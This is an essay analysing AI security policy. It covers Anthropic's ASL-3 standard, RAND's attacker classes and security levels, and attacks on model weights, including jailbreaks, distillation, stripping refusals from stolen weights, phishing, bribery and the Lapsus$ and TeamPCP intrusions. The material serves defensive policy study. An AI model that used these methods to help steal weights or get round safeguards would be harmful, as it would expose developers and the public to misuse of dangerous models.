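# Non-state attackers in AI security policy and the exclusion of state-resourced groups

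## What AI security policies protect and from whom

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies on how they will keep those models from causing catastrophic harm. These policies usually cover theft of the model, stating how well the company will protect it and often which attackers the protection should stop. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, did this in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. According to its version history, Anthropic gave the rules behind the standard their familiar form in October 2024, changed them slightly in May 2025 and completely rewrote them in February 2026.

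The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the standard as a high level of protection against "non-state attackers", but the detailed section sets a different boundary. There, Anthropic committed to stopping activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees, as well as state-sponsored hacking programmes that use broad techniques and do not target Anthropic specifically. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. The detailed section opens with a looser phrase, "most attackers", which fits this list better than "non-state attackers" does.

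Anthropic excluded state-resourced groups because the model should add little to the harm they can already do. That reason doesn't depend on whether a group belongs to a government, which suggests the mismatch is not just loose drafting. Assessing the reason requires knowing what a thief would steal.

### Model weights, theft and misuse

Nearly everything a large language model can do is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and at that price $1,000 buys about 200 million tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to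 run the model. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought an attacker might be able to work it out from them.

Most of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model's weights. When a customer uses Claude, the request goes through servers that Anthropic controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes other models, called classifiers, that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous answers. Slower monitoring systems review the traffic afterwards, and when someone finds a way around the classifiers, Anthropic aims to fix the weakness within days or weeks. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without any of these safeguards.

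Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard remains in any copy of the weights because the training is part of them. But as *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) notes, anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals through further training. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that a model might be unable to pass the company's misuse tests if its weights were public. Developers also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

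Theft is different from misuse, which means getting harmful help from the model through the normal product. Misuse usually involves a jailbreak, a request phrased so that the model ignores its restrictions. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* called the product the front door and stolen weights a back door. Anthropic addressed misuse in its Deployment Standards and theft in its Security Standards.

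Stealing a model's weights and jailbreaking it can both give an attacker the model without its safeguards, but the two methods are not equally useful to everyone. The ASL-3 standard addresses the risk that a model might help people with modest training make biological or chemical weapons. Experts Anthropic consulted said that such projects take a long time, often fail, and would need the model's help repeatedly. A jailbreak that works only briefly is of limited use for that, while stolen weights keep working. But stealing weights requires a break-in, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak from a web forum. Anthropic therefore judged in 2025 that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, one that reliably defeats all the safeguards, than through theft. It gave no figures, and the comparison would change if a thief published the weights online.

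Some attacks, such as distillation, fall between theft and misuse. In distillation, an attacker asks a model many questions through the normal product and trains another model on the answers. RAND listed this among the ways to steal a model's weights, even though the attacker never copies the weights file. Anthropic dropped distillation from its lower ASL-2 Security Standard in 2024, reasoning that the models under that standard were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter.

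### The vocabulary of an attack

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which routes they might use. For example, a criminal gang that wants to sell a model's weights might trick an engineer into giving up a password. The scope of a security standard is the set of attackers against whom the developer claims protection. Organised cybercrime groups were in scope for ASL-3, so a theft by such a group would count as a failure of the standard. The same defences may still lead an out-of-scope attacker to give up, but the developer does not promise that they will.

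Some break-ins start with a stolen password and others with a software flaw. The maker may have already fixed the flaw, but a victim who has not installed the update is still exposed. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed. If a gang finds a flaw in an engineer's web browser before the browser's maker does, the gang has a zero-day, and no update exists yet to protect the engineer.

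Even a zero-day rarely gives an attacker direct access to the weights. An attack chain is the sequence of steps from first entry to the attacker's goal. The gang, for example, might take over the engineer's laptop, use it to gain wider permissions on the company's network, find the servers that hold the weights and copy the files out. A novel attack chain is one that defenders have not seen before, and it often includes one or more zero-days. Blocking a single step can be enough to stop an attack. Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, so one compromised account should not be enough to reach them. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND estimates that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and copying that much data out slowly gives defenders time to notice.

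An insider is someone with legitimate access to the organisation, such as a contractor who copies files using a company-issued login. Insiders can skip the early steps of an attack, which is why the experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that they are a serious risk. Attribution means finding out who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. For instance, investigators who trace stolen files to a gang's server still have to find out whether a government paid the gang.

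### How a model's abilities set the level of security

Strong security costs money and slows research, and a model that can do little harm does not need it, so developers have tied the level of security to what the model can do. Karnofsky (2024) gave the general form of these "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* uses the same term for the company's own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that every policy in its original 2024 study set capability thresholds and committed the developer to protecting model weights from more sophisticated thieves as the models became more worrying.

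A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had four:

| What the model can do | Security required | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the thresholds below | ASL-2 | Most opportunistic attackers |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | Most attackers, with exceptions |
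| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | Most attackers, with exceptions |
| Substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 (expected) | State-level attackers |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | ASL-4 at least | State-level attackers |

The first weapons threshold is an example of such a trigger. Anthropic compared what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attacker had funding and up to a year, but no initial expertise. The difference is the uplift, which is how much the model increases the attacker's ability to do harm.

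Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections although it had not established that the model needed them. If the company could not provide the required security even by temporary means, its policy was to delete the weights.

That promise covered only Anthropic's own conduct, and the company has since loosened it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list on its own.

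### Why the policies name attackers as well as controls

The "then" part of Anthropic's commitment sets an overall requirement about which attackers its security should keep out, rather than a list of controls. The policy does also include specific controls, such as hardware keys, encryption and background checks.

One reason is that lists of security controls go out of date and leave gaps. RAND described 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories that run from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and warned that strong defences against one category do not protect against the others. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and RAND found that even many security experts did not know how accessible some attacks had become. A company could follow every item on a list written before such cables went on sale and still lose its weights to an attacker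 who used one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the policy's earlier editions. It says that a specific list of controls is "overly rigid" for future models, and that it is better to ask what a developer should be able to argue and about which attackers.

Another reason to name a class of attacker is that it connects the two halves of the if-then commitment. A threshold concerns what certain people could do with the model, so the natural requirement is to keep the model away from those people. A requirement to use hardware keys or encryption has no such link to weapons or AI research. Naming the attacker also helps a developer choose its controls. Eight of RAND's 38 attack methods were probably beyond the three weaker of its five classes of attack operation but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. A company concerned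 only with the weaker classes can leave out defences against those eight. Outsiders can also discuss a named attacker more easily than a list of controls. Few legislators can say whether two-person approval is enough, but they can have a view on whether a terrorist group should be able to steal a given model.

The drawback is that claims about attackers are much harder to check than claims about controls. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 and said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, against a target of 5 to 10%. An auditor could confirm both figures in a week or so, but could not confirm in the same way that a well-organised criminal group would fail. The nearest substitute is to hire skilled people to attack the company and see how far they get, which Anthropic says it does, but the result depends on how closely the hired attackers resemble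 the real ones. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in 2026, when it wrote that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Even so, the approach seems to me better than a list of controls that anyone can check but any competent thief can get round.

### Three questions about an attacker

The ASL-3 wording sorts attackers by who they are (a government, a gang, a rival company or an employee), what they can do (find zero-days, build new attack chains or keep trying for a year), and what they would gain from the model that they do not already have. The term "non-state" refers only to who the attacker is. Anthropic's treatment of broad, untargeted state hacking depends on method and skill, and its stated reason for leaving some groups out depends on what they would gain.

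An attacker's state backing, its hacking skill and how much a model would add to the harm it could do often vary independently. A government programme that sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of companies is state-backed, but it is no harder to stop than an ordinary criminal doing the same. A ransomware gang may be very good at breaking into networks but know no biology, in which case a model that can teach biology would add a lot to the harm it could do. A small extremist group with a trained chemist might have poor hackers but less to learn from a model.

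Each answer also depends on different evidence. Identifying the attacker requires attribution, which usually begins after the theft and may never reach a firm result. The main evidence of skill is past attacks, but RAND cautioned that this record understates the best attackers' abilities, since many of their operations stay hidden for years and most never become public. Estimating what a group would gain from the model requires testing the model and finding out what the group already knows. A developer can run the tests itself but has much less information about what a secretive group knows, and the case for leaving such a group out of scope needs both.

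## Ranking attackers by capability

To say which attackers its security should stop, a developer needs a way to rank them by ability. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them and what the attackers already have when they start. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attacks of the matching class.

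### The five classes of operation

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to the organisation |
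| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

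Infrastructure here means resources such as servers, software and accounts that attackers can reuse across operations. The figures are rough upper limits, and RAND treats the classes as points on a continuum rather than five separate kinds of attacker. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

The budgets cover only the operation itself, which makes the strongest attackers look cheaper than they are. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs an estimated $500,000 to find or buy. A government that already has such a flaw can use it on the next target for much less. A group mounting an OC4 operation from scratch would probably need far more than $10 million.

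RAND classes operations rather than attackers, so one attacker can run operations of several classes. The class names mention syndicates and institutions, but only as intuitive examples, and the definitions take precedence. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation. A capable hacking group's half-hearted attempt on a low-priority target is an OC2 operation, while an attempt in which it tries hard may be OC3. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

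Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is hard to translate into RAND's terms because RAND ranks operations, while the standard excludes state-resourced groups as attackers. If one of those groups sent out a mass phishing email, RAND would put the operation near the bottom of its scale, but Anthropic's wording seems to leave the group out of scope whatever it does.

### How experts scored the attack methods

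RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 attack methods. The study drew on interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts gave initial estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores, and later discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods. The final scores are therefore RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, not calculated averages. RAND disregarded any claim that known attacks contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not use a method they had already used several times.

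The scores run from 1 to 5, each covering a range of 20 percentage points, so 1 means up to a 20% chance of success and 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. A well-defended AI company should therefore do better than the scores suggest. But for methods that attack a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

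An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Running code on a random employee's laptop does not count unless the laptop helps the attacker get further. The experts had to consider both whether attackers could use a method and whether they would accept its cost and risk.

Within each class, the score describes the attacker best able to use that method. A note under RAND's table describes "a single arbitrary actor" instead, which would give lower numbers, but RAND says it gave its experts the first definition. A selection of the scores shows how the classes differ:

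| Attack method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that lacks an available update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Having zero-days available at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
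| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An amateur has roughly an even chance of tricking someone at an average technology company. The experts thought the best attackers in OC3, the class that includes organised criminals, had a 60 to 80% chance of success with a zero-day and the same chance with a bribe. A developer that wants to stop organised criminals therefore cannot assume they will use only known flaws.

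RAND counts eight methods that are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table lists nine, including military takeover, which is feasible only for OC5. Its introductory summary gives a looser figure of "about a dozen" methods that are beyond non-state attackers. Six of the nine methods in the table involve physical force, physical access or influence over people and organisations, such as getting past a building's access controls or placing an agent in a job, so a criminal group that hired better programmers would still lack most of these abilities.

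"Infeasible" is also a strong word for a score of 1, which allows up to a 20% chance of success. A one-in-five chance of losing a dangerous model is not negligible. Many of the true figures may be close to zero, but the scale doesn't distinguish them from figures near 20%.

### The mixture in OC3

OC3 contains world-renowned criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. A gang may have excellent tools but no access to sensitive systems, while an unhappy researcher may have access but no hacking skill. RAND grouped these dissimilar attackers because defending against each costs about the same, although the necessary defences only partly overlap. Its protections for this class combine the measures needed against all of them.

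The OC3 scores are harder to interpret because each one describes the attacker best able to use that method. The zero-day score may describe a criminal gang and another score an insider, so no single attacker necessarily has all the abilities in the column. Scoring this way is reasonable for a company that has to defend against the whole class, but a particular terrorist group would probably fall short of many of the scores.

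The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical break-ins, spying and attacks through suppliers. Two of the most contested subjects were access to large numbers of zero-days and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Most experts agreed that little was known about attacks specific to AI.

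A developer whose standard covers roughly the first three classes has fairly consistent expert advice about the attackers it promises to stop. The advice is much less consistent about the attackers it leaves out, so there is weak support for claiming that they would certainly succeed or that a little more spending would stop them.

### The five security levels

The security levels turn this ranking of attacks into a ranking of defences. RAND also listed a set of measures for each level, as a starting point for security teams rather than a formal standard:

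| Level | What the system should achieve | Some of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
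| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The assurance is weaker at the highest level, SL5. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most operations of the matching class, while a system at SL5 only has to be one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require government help.

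SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore requires a company to strengthen its protection against outsiders and also to treat its own employees as possible attackers, mostly by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and limiting what they can do with them.

RAND used the experts' scores to help assign each protection to a security level. Measures against an attack method start at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for that method. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so by this rule measures against it start at SL3. Planted job applicants score 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so measures against them start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the results over several rounds of consultation, so the scores alone do not determine the levels.

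The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but argued about details of SL3. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

### Why the number of attempts matters

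Both the scores and the security levels describe a single operation against a single target. Companies face many operations, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

A simple calculation shows how quickly it can rise. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND. Suppose that a weak attacker has a 2% chance of stealing a company's weights. This could describe an attack with three steps, each with a 27% chance of success, since 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 is about 0.02. If 100 such attackers try independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

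1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

A single strong attacker with a 50% chance of success is less dangerous than this group of weak attackers. Just 35 of them would together pose the same risk as the strong one. A company that prepared only for the most capable attacker on its list could therefore be ignoring most of its risk.

The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently. If all 100 attackers rely on the same flaw, and there is a 2% chance the company has it, they all succeed or all fail, and the total risk stays at 2%. Real attackers fall between these two cases. RAND notes that ready-made toolkits such as Metasploit let people with very little expertise search systems for known flaws, so many weak attackers will try the same things. A company that installs updates promptly can defeat many of them at once. It may also notice early attempts and fix the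 weakness before later ones, although attackers can learn from one another's failures.

The same arithmetic applies to strong attackers. If ten excluded groups each made one independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 89%. So repeated attempts are a reason to take weak attackers seriously, but they do not show that a company can safely ignore strong ones. Whether it can depends on how many attackers of each kind will try, which RAND's scale does not include. The figure of more than 100 OC4 operations a year covers all of a leading state's targets, of which AI developers may be a small part.

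RAND defines a security level by the class of operations a system would "likely" stop, but it does not attach a percentage to "likely". If it meant that the system stopped 90% of those operations, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeded. A developer could therefore meet its chosen level, assess every attacker correctly, and still have its weights stolen within a year.

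### Older government scales

US government bodies were ranking attackers about a decade before RAND's study. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorted them into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), by how they obtain software and hardware flaws. Attackers in Tiers I and II mostly use flaws others have already found. Those in Tiers III and IV have the money and skill to discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems.

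As an example of an attacker creating a flaw, the board cited a Soviet operation that began in the late 1970s. Soviet intelligence modified 16 IBM typewriters in US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad so that they transmitted every keystroke. The United States learned of it only through a tip from another country's intelligence service.

Unlike RAND, which ranked operations, the board ranked attackers, but it noted that a capable attacker may carry out a simple operation. Strong attackers usually try simple methods first to avoid exposing their best ones, so a company cannot infer from a simple attack that the attacker is weak.

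The board thought that good defences could handle Tiers I and II, and that the military would also need ways to limit the damage from Tiers III and IV. It considered a full defence against the top two tiers impossible, so the United States would have to rely partly on deterring those attackers with the threat of retaliation. The board expected this to work because only a few states had such abilities, those states had a lot to lose, and the United States could identify who was behind a very large attack. It did not expect deterrence to work on terrorist organisations or lone attackers, but it placed them in the low and middle tiers, where defence was more realistic.

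That reasoning leaves out a non-state group with top-tier abilities, which would be hard both to stop and to deter. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, included such groups in its older Cyber Prep scale. The highest of the scale's five levels covers nation-state militaries and any "very sophisticated and capable insurgent or terrorist group". MITRE placed professional intelligence organisations one level lower, so reaching the top level does not depend simply on being a state.

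*Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a source of threats by its capability, intent and choice of targets, among other qualities, and separates several that RAND combines. A highly capable gang might have no interest in AI, while an activist group determined to attack one AI company might have little skill. RAND's scores include the attacker's willingness in the chance of success, so the single number doesn't show why a score is high or low. If a method scores low because attackers currently find it too risky, the score could change as soon as the target becomes more valuable, even if no attacker becomes more skilled.

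The guide also has a sample list of attackers. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, summarises it in an outline called *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*. The list runs from individuals through groups and organisations to nation-states, with separate entries for trusted and privileged insiders. That avoids the mixture in OC3, but the list is little help in deciding how much protection a company needs, since a group or organisation could have almost any level of skill.

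### RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how developers could protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It reprints the definitions of OC1 to OC5 from RAND's 2024 study of weights, with the same budgets and staffing, and keeps that study's five security levels and nine categories of attack.

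The main changes arise because know-how is harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, and someone might overhear a valuable idea at a party. The new study lists 44 attack methods, including six specific to know-how, such as looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of employees in conversation, and learning from people who have left the company.

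Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also set separate levels for a developer's weights and its know-how. They renamed the original levels "weight security levels" and added "insight security levels", which build on them. A developer could protect its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at only the second if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights. Anyone who describes a company as "at SL3" therefore now needs to specify which asset they mean.

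The scoring changed too. In the new study, twenty experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. The results are not directly comparable with those of 2024. The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including attacks through the outside software that a company builds into its own, which had scored 1 for OC1 in 2024. The researchers attribute the success of such methods mainly to defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, rather than to attackers' skill.

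Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also pointed out that the value of stolen know-how depends on the thief. A group that steals a better training method needs data, engineers and enough computing power for training to use it, unlike a group that steals weights. Many non-state attackers have none of these, although they could sell the method to someone who has them.

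## Opportunistic and persistent non-state attackers

RAND's five classes rank attack operations by the resources and skill behind them, whereas Anthropic described its lower security standard, ASL-2, in terms of how attackers behave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-2 security that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic did not define "opportunistic", but in ordinary use an opportunistic attacker picks easy targets and moves on when one proves difficult. A persistent attacker chooses a particular target and keeps trying after failures.

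### How the two kinds differ

| | Opportunistic attacker | Persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Anyone with a weakness the attacker can already use | A particular organisation, or something only a few organisations have |
| After a failure | Moves on to someone else | Comes back later or tries another route |
| Resources | Little time or money per target, though the total may be large | More time per target, with or without much money |
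| Techniques | Mostly borrowed, since one method has to work on many victims | Borrowed at first, and new only if the attacker needs them and has the skill |

A gang that emails the same fake invoice to 10,000 companies is opportunistic. It doesn't care which companies pay, and a company that deletes the email will probably never hear from the gang again. A gang that keeps trying to steal one developer's model is persistent. It sends an engineer a link to a fake login page, and when she ignores it, the gang tries a contractor, then the help desk, and then waits for the company to fall behind on a software update.

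The first two rows of the table define the distinction. The other two describe what is usual, and there are many exceptions. A hacker who finds a flaw in popular software and uses it against everyone who runs that software is skilled but opportunistic. An activist who sends one company's staff a new fake email every week for a year is persistent but has almost no skill.

Persistence can partly make up for a lack of skill, just as large numbers of attackers can. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A more skilled attacker who has a 40% chance but tries only once is less likely to succeed. The weak attacker's true chance would be lower than 64%, because staff who catch one fake email will be looking out for the next, and someone who only knows how to steal passwords may never get past a hardware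 key.

RAND acknowledged that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, existing access and infrastructure, but it simplified these into a single ranking in which time and skill rise together. An amateur who keeps going for a year has no obvious place in it. RAND also used "opportunistic" in the name of its second class, OC2, which makes the word sound like a level of ability. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) uses it that way too, as one of three categories of sophistication alongside "established" and "emerging" actors. But the same paper describes a market in which commercial, criminal and free sources all offer sophisticated tools, so an attacker who looks only for easy victims may still be using them.

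### What Anthropic promised at each level

The ASL-2 measures mostly address the weaknesses that opportunistic attackers look for. Anthropic said that it would review its suppliers' security regularly, keep software up to date, train staff to configure systems properly and choose strong passwords, and store copies of the weights only on approved systems. It promised only that ASL-2 security would "likely" stop "most" such attackers, which is nearly the wording RAND used for its second security level.

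For ASL-3, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The commitment no longer uses the word "opportunistic", and its list of groups in scope sets no limit on their persistence or motivation, so it covers a criminal gang that tries for a year as well as one that tries for an afternoon.

A state-sponsored programme that specifically targets Anthropic is out of scope, but a gang that does the same is in scope. A non-state group is out of scope only if it has state-level resources or backing and can also build novel attack chains that use zero-days.

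### Other meanings of "persistent"

In the ASL-3 text, Anthropic used "persistent" to describe misuse attempts and employee access, not thieves. The Deployment Standard requires protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, meaning attempts by people who use the model through the normal product and keep trying new jailbreaks. A footnote about employees uses "persistent access" to mean standing permission to enter the systems that process the weights. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic also wrote that stolen weights could give a thief "persistent and unfettered access" to the model.

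Security professionals use "persistent" in another sense in the term "advanced persistent threat" (APT), which means a capable group that gets into a network and stays there. The term usually suggests a state, and RAND gives state actors as its example. Anthropic listed "APT-level actors" as out of scope for ASL-3 separately from nation-state attackers, so it presumably had some non-state groups in mind as well. Among non-state groups, ASL-3 excludes only those with exceptional resources and skill, not persistent attackers in general.

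Here, "persistent" means only that an attacker has chosen a target and keeps returning to it. It does not imply state backing, advanced tools or time spent hidden inside a network.

### The outside groups named in ASL-3

The ASL-3 standard covers five kinds of outside non-state group, but Anthropic did not publish a motive or method for each. It did list the routes of attack it considered, including employees' devices, suppliers, cloud systems and physical break-ins. Each group's likely behaviour is partly inferred from that list.

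Hacktivists break into computers for a political cause. A hacktivist who objects to AI might leak a developer's files to embarrass it, while one who thinks powerful models should be public might release the weights. They would probably start with easy methods, such as phishing emails and passwords left exposed online. A successful leak of the weights could do more damage than theft by a spy, because published weights are available to everyone, including people the hacktivist would not want to help.

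Anthropic listed criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups separately without explaining the difference. Presumably the first are small crews and the second are larger operations with more division of labour. Both want money, which they can get by demanding a ransom, selling stolen files or threatening to publish them. Google's report on cybercrime as a national security threat describes the business as collaboration between separate groups, often in different countries. When the authorities disrupt one group, others offering the same service quickly replace it.

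When gangs sell access to each other, victims find it harder to tell opportunistic attackers from persistent ones. One gang may break into a company by luck, find nothing it can use, and sell the access to a second gang, which sells it to a third. Each gang gives up easily, but to the company they look like a single persistent attacker.

Terrorist organisations are the group most closely connected to the weapons threshold that triggers ASL-3, since they might use a stolen model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. Few are likely to have strong hackers, but they could hire criminals, buy weights that someone else has stolen, recruit a sympathetic employee, or use threats to coerce one. Anthropic counted coercion of employees among the physical attacks it considered. A terrorist organisation might be very determined to get a dangerous model without caring which developer made it. It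 would then be persistent towards the industry as a whole but opportunistic in choosing between developers, and the developer with the weakest security would be most at risk.

Corporate espionage teams want secrets that give their client a commercial advantage, such as a rival's model or the methods behind it. They have good reason to stay with one target, because those secrets may exist in only one company. They also need to avoid getting caught, since the client could be ruined if the theft became public. Messages tailored to particular engineers and approaches through suppliers would suit them better than mass emails. They may also recruit one of the target's employees, and some rivals already have legitimate access.

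### Lapsus$ and Microsoft's source code

In March 2022, Microsoft published an account of Lapsus$, a group that stole data and either extorted its victims or leaked what it had taken. Microsoft classed it as a cybercriminal actor motivated by theft and destruction. The group bought passwords on criminal forums, searched public code for passwords left in it, and advertised to buy logins from employees of its target companies. If an account required confirmation on its owner's phone, the group sent repeated requests, hoping the owner would eventually approve one. It also phoned help desks to request password resets for privileged accounts, using a caller who sounded like a native English speaker and could answer security questions such as a mother's maiden name.

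Once inside a network, Lapsus$ used publicly available tools and exploited flaws that the victim had not fixed. It searched chat channels and internal documents for more passwords. It sometimes joined the calls where the victim's staff discussed how to respond to the attack. Microsoft did not report any zero-days among the group's methods.

Lapsus$ also breached Microsoft by compromising a single account, and CPO Magazine's *Lapsus$ Hackers Accessed and Published Source Code for Microsoft Bing* reports that the group took code for Bing, Cortana and Maps. Microsoft described the access as limited and said it does not rely on keeping its source code secret, which an AI developer could not say about its weights. RAND, however, cited the theft as one of several severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security.

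The group attacked telecoms companies, universities, retailers and hospitals, a range of victims that looks opportunistic. It also named the companies where it wanted to recruit insiders, and it had several other ways in when one failed, so those companies faced a persistent attacker that used techniques borrowed from others.

Several ASL-3 controls would have made these methods harder. Repeated phone requests do not work against a hardware key, and one bought login is not enough if a second person has to approve access to the weights. However, a group that can pay one employee might be able to pay two. Lapsus$ also boasted in public while its theft from Microsoft was still under way, which prompted Microsoft's security team to interrupt it. A quieter group using the same methods might have had much longer to continue the theft.

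### Intrusions at AI companies and their suppliers in 2026

Three cases from 2026 trace back at least partly to TeamPCP, a group that security companies classify as financially motivated. TeamPCP attacks the software supply chain by putting malicious code into components that other companies install, so one successful attack can spread to thousands of victims.

The first case began with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known flaws. According to Dream's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain*, TeamPCP first exploited a badly configured automated process at Trivy in late February. Trivy's maintainers did not replace all the compromised credentials. On 19 March, TeamPCP used some that still worked to tamper with 76 of the 77 version tags of one Trivy component, according to NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

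LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to more than 100 language model providers, used Trivy when building its releases. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the attackers used this build process to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole passwords and keys from the systems that installed them.

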